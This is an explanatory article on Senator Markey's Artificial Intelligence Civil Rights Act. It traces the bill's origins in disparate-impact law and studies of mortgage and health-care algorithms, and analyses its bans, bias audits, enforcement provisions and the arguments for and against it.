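# The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act: Senator Markey's bill and its bias audits

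## Where the bill came from and what it covers

The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act is a bill in the US Congress that would ban discriminatory algorithms in decisions about jobs, housing, credit, health care and similar matters. It would also require companies to check the algorithms used in these decisions for harm before use and every year afterwards. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 24 September 2024 and again on 2 December 2025. Congress has passed neither version.

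### Discrimination law and algorithms

US law distinguishes intentional discrimination from disparate impact. Intentional discrimination means treating a person worse because of race, sex or another protected trait. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking rule harms one group more than others without a good enough reason, even if nobody meant to discriminate. The Supreme Court established the idea in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. Duke Power, a North Carolina power company, had required a high school diploma and passing scores on aptitude tests for its better jobs. The requirements excluded far more Black than White workers, and the company could not show that they were related to job performance. Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991. In other areas of law, how far it applies depends on the statute, and courts still disagree about parts of it.

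Software has no motive to prove, so suits over biased algorithms tend to become disparate-impact suits, but the doctrine fits them awkwardly. Developers can leave race out of a model and still get racially skewed results, because a proxy such as a ZIP code or spending history may carry much the same information. Rejected applicants also can't see which factors counted. Most mortgage lenders, for instance, rely on underwriting systems from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy about half of American mortgages. Reporters at The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, wrote for the Online Journalism Awards that not even the companies' federal regulator knows exactly how these systems work.

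Companies also often use a vendor's software to make these decisions. Derek Mobley sued Workday, a maker of personnel software, in 2023, alleging that its screening tools had discriminated against him by race, age and disability when he applied for jobs at companies that used them. According to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court refused to treat Workday as an employment agency but accepted that it could be the employers' "agent", because they had plausibly given it the work of rejecting and advancing candidates. The claims that survived two rounds of motions to dismiss were disparate-impact claims, according to another law firm's account, Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.

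In May 2025 the judge let the age claims go forward as a nationwide collective action. *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) described the bar for that step as low. In January 2026 Workday argued that the federal age-discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, and HR Dive reported that two federal appeals courts have held the same. On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday produce two key categories of evidence that the plaintiffs wanted (CDF Labor Law, 2026). Three years after Mobley filed the suit, the parties were still disputing who must hand over the data that would show whether the software discriminates.

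### The evidence behind the bill

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a Senate speech of 21 November 2024, Markey cited a "2019 report" as finding that lenders were 80 percent more likely to reject Black mortgage applicants than similar White ones, "due in part to biased mortgage approval algorithms". GBH News' *'Unacceptable': Markey reintroduces legislation to combat bias in artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes him using the same words in December 2025. The number matches an analysis that The Markup published in August 2021, detailed in *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (Martinez, 2021). The loan data, rather than the analysis, dates from 2019.

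The Markup started with more than 17 million records that lenders must file under federal law. It narrowed them to about 2.4 million applications for ordinary home-purchase loans without government insurance that lenders had either made or denied. It then held 17 variables constant using a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor shifts the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. The variables included income, loan size and property value, as well as two ratios that had only recently become public, debt to income and loan to home value. The Markup found that Black applicants were 1.8 times as likely to be denied as comparable White applicants, Native American applicants 1.7 times, Asian and Pacific Islander applicants 1.5 times and Latino applicants 1.4 times.

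These figures are ratios of odds, which are larger than the corresponding ratios of probabilities. If lenders denied 10 percent of White applicants, 1.8 times the odds would mean denying about 16.7 percent of comparable Black applicants, a rate 67 percent higher rather than 80 percent higher.

A larger problem for Markey's version is that the study measured lenders' decisions. The public records identify which automated underwriting system a lender used but omit that system's recommendation, which the lender can override. So the regression could not show whether a disparity came from a biased algorithm, a biased loan officer, or a difference in risk that the data did not capture. The industry emphasized the last possibility. The records contain no credit scores or credit histories, and the Mortgage Bankers Association's *MBA Statement on The Markup's 'Flawed Analysis' of Mortgage Lending*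 argued that no one can assess fair lending without them. Martinez conceded the gap but pointed out that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which has the scores, had found higher denial rates for people of color even at equal scores.

Better data have since supported the critics on much of this. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) used confidential application files and found that observable risk factors explain most of the racial gap in denials. Risk factors missing from their data account for at least part of the remaining 1 to 2 percentage points. But they also found that underwriting systems that don't use race as an input approve minority applicants less often, because those applicants tend to have lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to what they own. These findings are weak evidence of intentional bias, but they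 only begin a disparate impact inquiry, which also considers whether the gap is justified and whether a fairer method would work as well.

Newer software has revived the older worry. Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* includes the abstract of an experiment in which four finance scholars gave language models real loan applications and varied the race and credit score. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White ones. The scholars were able to remove this disparity. Their experiment tested the algorithm itself, whereas the 80 percent figure did not come from such a test.

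The other study that advocates rely on is about health care, and it examined the algorithm itself. Obermeyer and colleagues' *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) analyzed a commercial risk score that hospitals and insurers used to select patients for extra help with complex conditions. The score did not use race, yet Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. They traced the disparity to the software's use of the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for illness. Because access to care is unequal, the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so a model can predict spending accurately and still rank Black patients too low. The study remains one of the clearest demonstrations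 of how a proxy works, but its evidence comes from one product in one hospital's records from before 2019, so it cannot show how common the error is today.

### From earlier bills to S. 5152

The idea of compulsory checks goes back to the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon and others first introduced in 2019 and which would have made companies assess the effects of their automated decision systems. The Markup reported in *Markup Mortgage Industry Investigation Cited in Support of Algorithmic Accountability Bill* (2022) that Wyden's summary of the 2022 version cited its mortgage investigation. The ban on discriminatory uses of data came from another bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022, whose section on civil rights and algorithms combined such a ban with basic duties of AI governance.

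In December 2023 the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, a legal advocacy group, combined these pieces in a model bill, the *Online Civil Rights Act* (2023). According to the group's summary, the drafters adapted the 2022 privacy bill and took concepts from the Algorithmic Accountability Act, proposals in California and the District of Columbia, and an earlier Markey bill on social media algorithms. Section 102 of the model bill already contains the two-stage audit. A company first assesses whether harm is plausible, and must hire an independent auditor for a full evaluation only if it is. A company that uses the algorithm then repeats the process each year.

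In Congress, meanwhile, early drafts of the American Privacy Rights Act, the 2024 successor to the privacy bill, kept that bill's civil-rights section, but a new draft on 20 June 2024 dropped it, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Many privacy groups withdrew their support, according to Nextgov's *House pivots on data privacy bill, removing algorithmic discrimination coverage* (2024). Five days after the new draft appeared, more than fifty organizations signed the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Society Letter to House Energy and Commerce Committee Leadership* (2024), which asked the committee to restore the ban and the auditing provisions or stop the bill.

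Markey's bill followed in September and put those provisions in separate legislation. The printed text, the *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2024* (2024), does not acknowledge the Lawyers' Committee, but its section 102 has the same title and the same two stages as the model's, and long stretches of the wording match. Markey dropped the model's rules on data security and consent for training data, along with its labels for AI-generated content. He also reduced a right to an explanation to a study of whether one is feasible.

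Markey also narrowed the definition of harm. In the model bill, harm is any adverse effect that is more than trivial. In the 2024 bill, such an effect counts only if it is based on a protected characteristic, involves force, coercion, harassment, intimidation or detention, or infringes a constitutional right. A tenant-screening program that randomly confuses applicants with strangers who have criminal records would cause harm under the model bill, but probably not under Markey's. Because a plausible harm triggers the outside audit, the narrower definition also limits when that audit is required.

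Markey introduced the 2024 bill as S. 5152 with one co-sponsor, Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, of which Markey is a member. Government Executive (2025) reported that the bill did not get out of committee before the session ended.

The 2024 bill had no House companion. LegiPlex's bill tracker page, *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2024* (2024), lists none, and Fontaine (2025), in *Legislation from Summer Lee, Democratic colleagues would combat discriminatory AI*, described House members as "introducing" the measure in December 2025 while Markey was "reintroducing" his. But a press release from Rep. Pramila Jayapal's office, *Jayapal, Markey, Clarke, Lee Reintroduce AI Civil Rights Act* (2025), uses "reintroduce" for the House members too. The bill can also be confused with Markey's Eliminating BIAS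 Act of December 2023, which would set up civil rights offices in federal agencies that use AI. That bill gained a House companion in November 2024, as Government Executive reported in *House Dems join push to create AI-focused civil rights offices across government* (2024).

### What the bill covers

Almost everything in the 2024 bill depends on the term "consequential action". This is an act likely to materially affect, or materially contribute to, a person's access to something on the bill's list, or its cost or terms. The list includes employment, housing, credit, insurance, health care, education (including exam proctoring), utilities and internet service, legal services, elections, government benefits, and any business open to the public. A single entry covers policing, sentencing, immigration enforcement, intelligence work and child welfare. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the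 consumer protection agency that would write the rules, could add to the list.

It is less clear how far the bill would bind the police or the immigration service themselves. The duties fall on any "person" who develops or uses an algorithm in interstate commerce, but the text does not define "person". A company that sells risk scores to a court is plainly covered, though the court itself may not be.

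A "covered algorithm" is a computational process that plays a part, even a small one, in a consequential action and is derived from machine learning, natural language processing, other AI techniques, or anything of similar or greater complexity. Ranking résumés, affecting who sees a housing advertisement, and preparing material that helps a human decide all count, so a company could not avoid the bill by having an employee approve the result. A simple cutoff, such as rejecting every applicant below a fixed income, would presumably fall outside the definition, though it might be covered if machine learning had produced it. The FTC could also modify this definition.

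The bill assigns duties to developers and deployers. A developer designs, codes, customizes, produces or substantially modifies an algorithm that it intends for such uses or that is reasonably likely to end up in them. A deployer, such as an employer, landlord or bank, uses one commercially. One firm can be both. If a landlord uses a general-purpose program to screen tenants, and nobody else meets the definition of a developer, the landlord takes on the developer's duties too.

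The 2024 bill would apply to deployers of any size, so a landlord with three apartments and a subscription to a tenant-screening service would be covered, just like a national bank. By contrast, Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, applies only to employers with at least 15 workers. The Lawyers' Committee's model bill also had no exemption for small firms, but unlike Markey's bill, it reserved some extra governance duties for a "large business", such as one with $250 million in annual revenue.

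The bill protects more characteristics than most federal law does. Besides race, color, religion, sex, disability, age and national origin, it covers limited English proficiency, biometric information, veteran status, genetic information, medical conditions, familial status, source of income and income level. An algorithm that gives tenants lower scores because they pay with housing vouchers would therefore be open to challenge. Income level doesn't include a person's ability to pay for the specific thing being offered. Without that exception, ordinary lending decisions would be open to challenge too.

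### The ban and the test for disparate impact

Section 101 bars developers and deployers from offering, licensing, promoting, selling or using a covered algorithm in a way that discriminates on the basis of a protected characteristic, or "causes or contributes to a disparate impact", in connection with a consequential action. Because the ban covers sale as well as use, a plaintiff in Mobley's position would not need to argue that the vendor was someone else's agent.

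The ban has three exceptions. Companies may run an algorithm solely to test it for discrimination or to check that they comply with federal law, and may bring in an independent auditor to do so. They may also use one solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The ban does not apply to private clubs that are not in fact open to the public.

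A difference in outcomes between groups is an unlawful disparate impact only if the company fails to demonstrate that the practice causing it is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest, or if an alternative could serve the same interest with less difference between groups. The structure of this test resembles the one in employment law, but several details differ.

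| Question | Employment law (Title VII) | Lawyers' Committee model, 2023 | The 2024 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the company show? | The practice is job related and consistent with business necessity | The practice is necessary to a substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest | Same as the model |
| Who must prove a less discriminatory alternative? | The plaintiff, who must also show that the employer refused to adopt it | The complainant | The text does not assign the burden |
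| Can a court judge the whole process at once? | Only if the plaintiff shows that its parts cannot be separated for analysis | Yes, unless the company proves otherwise | Yes, unless the company proves that the algorithm is separable |

The rule on judging the algorithm as a whole is probably the most useful to plaintiffs. Title VII normally requires them to identify the particular practice that caused the harm. An outsider may be unable to do that when a model combines hundreds of inputs, and the bill would make the company that built or bought the model responsible for analyzing its components.

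It is harder to tell who must prove that an alternative existed, because Markey's text omits the words "a complainant shows", which the Lawyers' Committee's model used. Courts usually make the person who brings a claim prove its elements, so a judge might well put the burden on the plaintiff anyway. But a plaintiff could argue that the omission was deliberate. The 2024 bill also lacks Title VII's requirement that the employer have refused the alternative, so it is unclear whether a company could be liable for not using a method it had never heard of.

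Mortgage underwriting shows why this matters. A bank whose race-blind system approves Black applicants at a lower rate would answer that credit scores and debt levels predict default, and it would have a reasonable case based on the findings of Bhutta and colleagues. The dispute would then be over whether another model, perhaps one that counted years of on-time rent payments, could predict default as well with a smaller gap. Building and testing such a model requires loan files, which the bank has and the applicant does not.

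## What the audits would require

Sections 102 and 201 of the 2024 bill would make companies look for algorithmic discrimination themselves, because a ban on it achieves little if nobody notices it.

In a hypothetical case, a vendor sells a score that predicts, from credit records, eviction filings and income, whether a tenant will pay the rent. A landlord with several thousand apartments buys it and turns away applicants who score too low. In the bill's terms, the vendor is the developer and the landlord is the deployer.

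### The check before use

Before offering the score to anyone, the vendor must judge whether any expected use could plausibly cause harm. The landlord must do the same for its own intended use before it starts. Both must repeat the check before a material change, such as a new data source, but the repeat may cover only the effects of that change. The bill calls this short check a "preliminary evaluation" and leaves the method to the company, at least until the FTC writes rules.

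A company that finds harm implausible must record the use it has in mind, how it checked and why it reached that conclusion. It sends the record to the FTC and can go ahead without waiting for a reply. A company that finds harm plausible must hire an independent auditor to carry out a full pre-deployment evaluation. The vendor and the landlord decide separately, so one might hire an auditor while the other does not.

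The independent audit depends on what the company finds in its own check, a condition that short descriptions of the bill easily omit. *The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act*, Markey's section-by-section summary, first says that companies must "evaluate and audit" their algorithms before and after use, and explains the condition only afterwards.

The vendor in the example would have trouble honestly avoiding an auditor. The bill's test is only whether it is plausible that a use "may" result in harm, which is a low bar. Credit scores also tend to be lower for minority applicants, as Bhutta and colleagues found in mortgage lending. The vendor's best argument would be that harm must occur "on the basis of" a protected characteristic and that its score does not use race. But the bill's definition of disparate impact contains the same phrase, and there it plainly includes unintended effects.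 The vendor could reply that several provisions list harm and disparate impact separately, which suggests that they are different, and the text does not settle the point.

### What the auditor examines

The vendor's auditor must describe the score in enough detail for a person with ordinary skill in the field to understand how it works and what its risks and limits are. Much of the description covers how the vendor built the score, including its inputs and outputs, the measures of performance, the sources of personal data and the vendor's legal authority to use that data. The auditor must also identify any other algorithm that went into the product, such as a language model used to sort eviction records.

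To check for discrimination, the auditor must assess whether the training data sufficiently represented the groups that the score is likely to affect and whether the vendor sufficiently tested the score across those groups. For example, recent immigrants with short credit histories might be rare in the data, so the score might predict poorly for them. The auditor must then describe any potential for harm or disparate impact, alternatives that could prevent or reduce harm, and ways for the vendor to monitor the product after it goes on sale.

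Testing across groups depends on knowing who belongs to which group, and a vendor of rental scores may have no record of applicants' race. The bill does not require companies to collect this information. If it is missing, the auditor must describe the alternative methods the vendor used, which might include estimating race from surnames and neighborhoods. Such estimates contain errors, so a small measured gap between groups could be hard to interpret.

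The landlord's evaluation covers how the score is used in a particular place. Its auditor must consider whether the score is necessary and proportionate to the landlord's purpose, and describe the process the score would replace or improve. If leasing staff used to phone applicants' previous landlords, a reader could ask whether the score is fairer or more accurate than those calls. The auditor also examines the data the landlord plans to feed in and any extra testing the landlord has done for local conditions. A score that works well nationally might fail in a city whose court records list dismissed eviction cases alongside successful ones.

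The landlord's evaluation must address the potential for disparate impact among the landlord's own applicants, but unlike the vendor's, it does not have to cover whether the score was tested sufficiently across demographic groups. To help the landlord, Section 202 would require the vendor to share, on reasonable request, its evaluation report and the information the landlord needs for its own. The vendor must also either cooperate with the landlord's auditor or pay for an independent assessment of its own practices and share the result. A company that both builds and uses an algorithm may combine the two evaluations if it meets the requirements for each.

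### The yearly check and the size of a gap

Suppose the landlord receives 1,000 applications from each of two racial groups in the first year. It approves 600 applicants (60 percent) in the first group and 420 (42 percent) in the second. The ratio of the lower approval rate to the higher is 0.70.

The landlord must now carry out a "preliminary impact assessment" to identify any harm the score caused during the year. It needs an auditor only if it finds that harm occurred, whereas a plausible harm was enough to require one before the score was used. If it finds no harm, it again files an explanation with the FTC.

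An employer with the same numbers could compare them with a familiar benchmark, the four-fifths rule. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and other federal agencies adopted the rule in guidelines in 1978. Under the current text (EEOC, 2024), agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Four-fifths of 60 percent is 48 percent, so the employer would be 60 approvals short of the threshold.

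The rule is only a rough guide. A smaller difference can count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. With 1,000 applicants in each group, chance alone would almost never produce a gap of 18 percentage points. A landlord who approved six of ten applicants from one group and four of ten from another would have an even lower ratio, 0.67, but chance could easily produce it. The result also depends on whether one compares acceptances or rejections. An employer that accepts 95 percent of one group and 80 percent of another passes with a ratio of 0.84, although it rejects the second group four times as often.

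The guidelines may soon be rescinded. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that they are unconstitutional because they make employers liable for unequal results without regard to likely intent, and so push them toward race-based decisions. As of July 2026, the EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November rescinding its guidelines, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review, which noted that other agencies could keep applying them. By October the proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The Justice Department's opinion does not bind the courts, but its reasoning would also threaten the bill's ban, which does not depend on intent either.

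The 2024 bill sets no numerical threshold, such as the four-fifths rule, for either the yearly check or the ban. That avoids the arbitrary results of a fixed cutoff, but it leaves the landlord to decide whether a ratio of 0.70 is a harm. The landlord could reason that the score merely reflects applicants' payment histories, record a finding of no harm, and wait to see whether the FTC disagrees.

If the landlord identifies harm, an independent auditor must conduct a full impact assessment. The auditor assesses the harm, describes the extent of any disparate impact and explains how the score produced it. The assessment also covers the data the landlord entered, whether the vendor used those data for further training, and whether the outputs matched expectations. It must describe what the landlord did to reduce harm, including how it trained its staff.

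The auditor reports to the landlord, who has 30 days to send the vendor a summary. Markey's account of the bill has the auditor sending the report to both, but the text does not provide for that. Once a year the vendor must review all the summaries it has received, compare the score's performance in actual use with its performance in testing, check whether landlords are following their contracts, and decide whether the product needs changes.

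This arrangement could miss harm spread across many small customers. A hundred landlords with twenty applicants each might all see too few rejections to notice a pattern, and all file findings of no harm. The vendor would then receive no summaries, even though the combined records of all 2,000 applicants might show a clear gap. The FTC's rules on when a developer may ask deployers for more information could reduce the problem, but they would not require the vendor to ask.

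### What follows from an audit

Section 201 requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent and mitigate any harm that an evaluation or assessment identifies. The landlord, for example, might stop counting dismissed eviction cases or have staff review applicants who fall just below the cutoff. Before offering or using an algorithm, developers and deployers must also consult the communities it will affect.

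Companies must then certify, based on the results, that the algorithm is unlikely to cause harm or disparate impact, that its benefits to the people it affects probably outweigh its harms to them, and that it is unlikely to lead to deceptive practices. The comparison of benefits and harms covers only the people affected, so the landlord's savings on unpaid rent would not count, though the landlord could argue that fewer defaults keep rents down. The auditor need not agree with the certification, and the bill does not name anyone to receive it.

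The certification relies on a definition of harm that, unlike the ban on disparate impact, has no exception for effects that a company can justify. Suppose that the score is necessary for predicting unpaid rent and that no fairer alternative would work. The landlord would have a defense under the ban, even with a ratio of 0.70. If the gap still counts as harm, the landlord could not honestly certify that harm is unlikely, so section 201 would forbid what section 101 allows. If harm means only adverse treatment because of race itself, the landlord could sign the certificate, but many companies could also avoid an auditor. Congress would need to choose between these readings or leave the choice to the FTC and the courts.

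The bill also bars the vendor from knowingly offering the score for any consequential action that its pre-deployment evaluation didn't cover. The landlord would break the law if it began using the score to screen applicants for maintenance jobs, unless it had evaluated that use or agreed to take on a developer's responsibilities. These limits matter for products that spread easily from one market to another, as credit scores have.

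Much of what auditors find would become public. Within 30 days of completing a full evaluation, a full impact assessment or a developer's annual review, a company would have to send it to the FTC and post a summary on its website. The company would also have to keep its records for at least five years and give them to Congress on request. It would have to remove personal data from what it publishes and could also remove trade secrets. The vendor's trade secrets might include the variables and weights that an outside researcher would most want to see.

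The FTC would publish the filings in a repository where anyone could search and download them. Its first annual report on the filings would be due within two years of the bill becoming law, and the repository within another 180 days, so the public might wait about two and a half years. It is unclear whether the repository would include findings that no harm was plausible. The short check is formally the first stage of a pre-deployment evaluation, and the FTC must publish each evaluation it receives. However, the 30-day deadline and the duty to post a summary apply only to the full forms.

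Companies would also have to publish a fixed notice that the audit "does not guarantee that this algorithm is safe" or complies with all applicable laws. The notice opens with a statement that "the audit of this algorithm" took place. Read literally, the bill requires this wording even from a company that did only the short check and never hired an auditor. Rental applicants could therefore see an audit mentioned on the website of a landlord who had decided that none was necessary.

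### Human alternatives and appeals

The 2024 bill would give the FTC two years to decide in which cases a deployer must let people opt out of an algorithm and have a human make the decision. The FTC would have to weigh the stakes of the decision, the cost and practicality of a human alternative, and the risk of harm to other people.

A second set of FTC rules, due by the same deadline, would specify when people may appeal a decision to a human. Appeals would have to be free, easy to use and accessible to people with disabilities. Where appropriate, the FTC would have to require a way to correct personal data, such as somebody else's eviction in an applicant's file. The rules would also have to specify training for the people who hear appeals. How much applicants gained would depend on whether the FTC required landlords to offer an appeal after every rejection or only in a narrow set of cases.

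### Who decides and who pays

The design's most obvious weakness is that the company decides whether it needs an auditor. A vendor that expects an expensive and embarrassing evaluation has a reason to find harm implausible, and the bill does not require the FTC to approve that finding. The landlord has the same incentive every year, when the threshold for needing an auditor is higher.

The bill does limit this discretion. A company must give its reasons in a document that the FTC receives, which is riskier than doing nothing. Within 18 months of enactment, the FTC must also specify the information and factors companies must consider in both short checks. The FTC could require landlords to compare approval rates by group, or list tenant screening as a use in which harm is ordinarily plausible. Strong rules would leave companies much less discretion than vague ones, which would leave the decision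 largely to them.

When a company hires an auditor, it chooses and pays that person. The bill disqualifies anyone who has worked on the algorithm or has a financial interest in a company that uses or sells it, apart from the routine audit fee. It also excludes anyone who is an employee or contractor of such a company during the audit. Read literally, this would disqualify the auditor for having a contract to do the audit, an error that the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025) corrects. The employment rule applies only during the audit, so an auditor could advise the vendor on other products until the day before it starts and hope for more of that work afterwards.

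Clients normally pay their auditors in financial auditing, where other safeguards apply. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) discuss several that the 2024 bill lacks, including limits on selling other services to the client, legal liability for false assurance and selection of auditors by the government. They also argue that auditors need standardized training and accreditation. All six researchers list an affiliation with BABL AI, a company that carries out such audits, so they have a commercial interest in auditing becoming a recognized profession. They found that most proposed laws concentrate on independence and offer little guidance on auditors' qualifications or procedures. That criticism applies to the 2024 bill, which requires "objective and impartial judgment" but no license, degree or experience.

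Lam and colleagues also distinguish audits, which test a system against fixed criteria and end in a determination such as pass or fail, from impact assessments, which can end in an open list of risks. By that standard, most of what the bill requires is impact assessment, even when an independent auditor does the work. Two competent auditors could examine the landlord's ratio of 0.70, agree on every number and still give different advice.

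The bill also has no effective date, and federal laws normally take effect on enactment. Companies would therefore have to begin their short checks up to 18 months before the FTC's deadline for explaining what to consider in them. The bill makes no allowance for algorithms already in use. A landlord who had been using the score for years would have no pre-deployment evaluation, yet the ban on unevaluated uses could apply from the first day.

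A favorable audit would not protect the landlord from a lawsuit. The ban in section 101 has no exception for companies that have completed their evaluations, so rejected applicants could still challenge the gap. This gives landlords a reason to find and fix problems early. It might also discourage some from looking closely, because a full assessment would put the disparity in a written record that would go to the FTC and help future plaintiffs build a case.

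## Enforcement, supporters and critics

Under the 2024 bill, the FTC, state officials and the people affected could all sue a company for any breach of the ban, the audit duties or the notice requirements. They could sue over a missing web page as well as a discriminatory score.

### Three ways to enforce the bill

Section 401 of the bill treats every breach as a violation of an FTC rule against unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC usually can't fine a company for its first unfair practice, but it can ask a court for a penalty for each rule violation if the company knew or should have known that it was violating the rule.

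The FTC normally has no authority over banks, most nonprofits, airlines, or telephone companies acting as common carriers. The bill would lift those limits when the FTC enforces it. Otherwise the agency could not act against a bank with a biased lending model or a nonprofit hospital with a risk score like the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied. The FTC could also hire up to 500 people for this work. The bill authorizes "such sums as may be necessary" to pay them, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money in separate legislation.

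Section 402 lets state attorneys general, and state data protection authorities where they exist, sue in federal court on behalf of residents. They could seek compensation for residents, court orders, and civil penalties of $15,000 per violation or 4 percent of the company's average annual revenue over the previous three years, whichever is greater. For a firm with average annual revenue of $10 million, 4 percent is $400,000, which the per-violation total would exceed at the 27th violation. For a firm with $1 billion, 4 percent is $40 million, which the total would exceed at the 2,667th.

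Below that point, the number of violations does not change the penalty. Read literally, the bill sets an amount rather than a maximum, so the $10 million firm would face a $400,000 penalty for posting one notice late. European data protection law also uses 4 percent of revenue, but as part of a maximum. For firms with less than $375,000 in revenue, the flat sum is always larger than 4 percent of revenue. A landlord who collects $60,000 a year from three apartments would face a penalty of $15,000 for a first violation, a quarter of annual revenue.

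Section 403 would let any individual or class of individuals sue. A court could award the greater of triple their losses or $15,000 per violation, plus punitive damages and attorneys' fees. A rejected tenant who lost a $50 application fee and then paid $100 a month more elsewhere for a year would have lost $1,250, or $3,750 when tripled. The $15,000 minimum would make such a case worth bringing. By comparison, workers who win a disparate-impact claim under Title VII can receive back pay and court orders but no punitive damages.

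The total would depend on what counts as one violation, which the bill does not define. In the earlier example, the landlord rejected 580 of the 1,000 applicants in the group with the lower approval rate. If using the score was a single violation, the statutory sum would be $15,000. If each rejection was a violation, it would be $8.7 million. A court might count only the 180 people whom the landlord would have approved at the other group's rate, for a total of $2.7 million.

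People would not be bound by arbitration clauses they signed before a dispute arose, or by waivers of the right to join a class action. Many people accept such terms when they apply for a job or open an account, so without this provision companies could keep many claims out of court. Plaintiffs would have to notify the FTC and their state attorney general before suing. Both would have 60 days to decide whether to join the case, but neither could block it.

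In federal court, plaintiffs would also have to show a concrete injury, because the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that a breach of a statute is not enough by itself. Rejected applicants could probably show one, but a person whose only complaint was a missing audit summary probably could not. Officials would therefore have to do most of the enforcement of the audit duties, and they may need insiders to tell them when a company's finding of no harm is false. The bill would bar companies from retaliating against people who report violations.

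### What supporters expect

The Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal listed more than sixty endorsers when the bill was reintroduced in December 2025. Most are civil rights, labor, disability, consumer and religious groups, but the list also includes Sam Levine, who used to run the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection. Some of the support is older. In *Senator Markey’s AI Civil Rights Act Endorser Quotes*, from Markey's office, the National Hispanic Media Coalition said it was proud to support him "once again".

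Damon Hewitt, who leads the Lawyers' Committee, argued that AI tools can repeat past discrimination because developers train them on records of it. The group wrote in its announcement that the bill would require independent audits to prevent this (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, 2025). Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, wants companies to show that their tools are accessible and fair before the public encounters them. Both statements are somewhat stronger than the 2024 text, which requires an independent audit only under certain conditions.

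The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objects to "black box" systems that few people understand but that affect loans, job offers and parole. The bill would give the public more information about such systems in general, but rejected applicants would have no right to an explanation of the decision in their case. New America's Open Technology Institute praised a "right to a human review", although the FTC would decide when people have that right.

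Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference expects the bill to improve accuracy as well as reduce discrimination. A less noticed part of section 201 would require an algorithm to perform as advertised and at a level that a person with ordinary skill in the field would consider reasonable. A tenant-screening program that mixes up applicants at random could fail this requirement even if it causes no "harm" as the bill defines it. The Leadership Conference was still seeking an enforceable federal law in August 2026, when it issued *Civil Rights Advocates on Senate Commerce Committee Markup* (2026).

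The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, views the bill as also protecting people who already have jobs. Its advocacy director, Jody Calemine, pointed to employers that use AI to monitor, discipline and fire workers. The bill's list of consequential actions includes pay, worker management and termination, and section 405 preserves employers' existing duties to bargain with unions over algorithms.

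UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights group, complained that the officials responsible for enforcing the law ignore this kind of discrimination. That is an argument for letting individuals sue, because their cases would not depend on an agency's priorities.

### Objections and replies

Business groups have argued against comparable duties in state bills. Their statements below concern bills in California and Connecticut, so they apply to Markey's bill only by analogy.

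NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, told Connecticut legislators that a patchwork of state AI laws would make compliance hard for small businesses. Markey's bill would place many duties on small firms. Besides the yearly check, the landlord with three apartments would have to consult affected communities before using the score, publish a detailed disclosure, keep old versions of it online for ten years, and give applicants a notice of up to 500 words. The vendor would have to help by sharing its evaluation, and the FTC would write a template for the short notice, but the landlord would still have these duties. Congress could exempt small landlords who use a product only as its vendor intended, since the vendor would still have to evaluate it.

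NetChoice also argued that Connecticut's consumer protection and privacy laws already cover the risks of AI. At the federal level, civil rights laws already ban discrimination in jobs, housing and credit, whether or not a company uses software. But those laws don't generally require companies to test software before using it, and a vendor's liability is unsettled, as Mobley's suit shows. A rejected job applicant could sue under both Title VII and Markey's bill, and the court would have to apply two slightly different tests to the same software. The bill would also add to other federal, state and local duties rather than replace them.

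Some conservatives object that liability for unequal results pushes companies toward quotas. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel made this argument about the EEOC's guidelines. In 2015, the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act but warned that claims based on statistics alone could lead to numerical quotas. If the landlord lowered the cutoff for one race until the ratio reached 0.8, that would be intentional discrimination, which the bill also bans. The landlord could instead lawfully stop counting dismissed eviction cases for everyone, or show that the score is necessary and that no fairer alternative exists.

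These defenses answer only part of the objection, because a company might quietly adjust its results to avoid an expensive trial. The fixed damages would make this more tempting than it is under Title VII. Some vendors already adjust their models with group outcomes in mind. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside researchers inspected seven models from pymetrics, a hiring-software company, and found that it had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Such a model can apply the same rule to every applicant, yet its maker chose the rule partly for its racial effects. Supporters would say the maker had found a less discriminatory alternative, while some critics would call the rule a soft quota, and the bill does not specify how to tell them apart.

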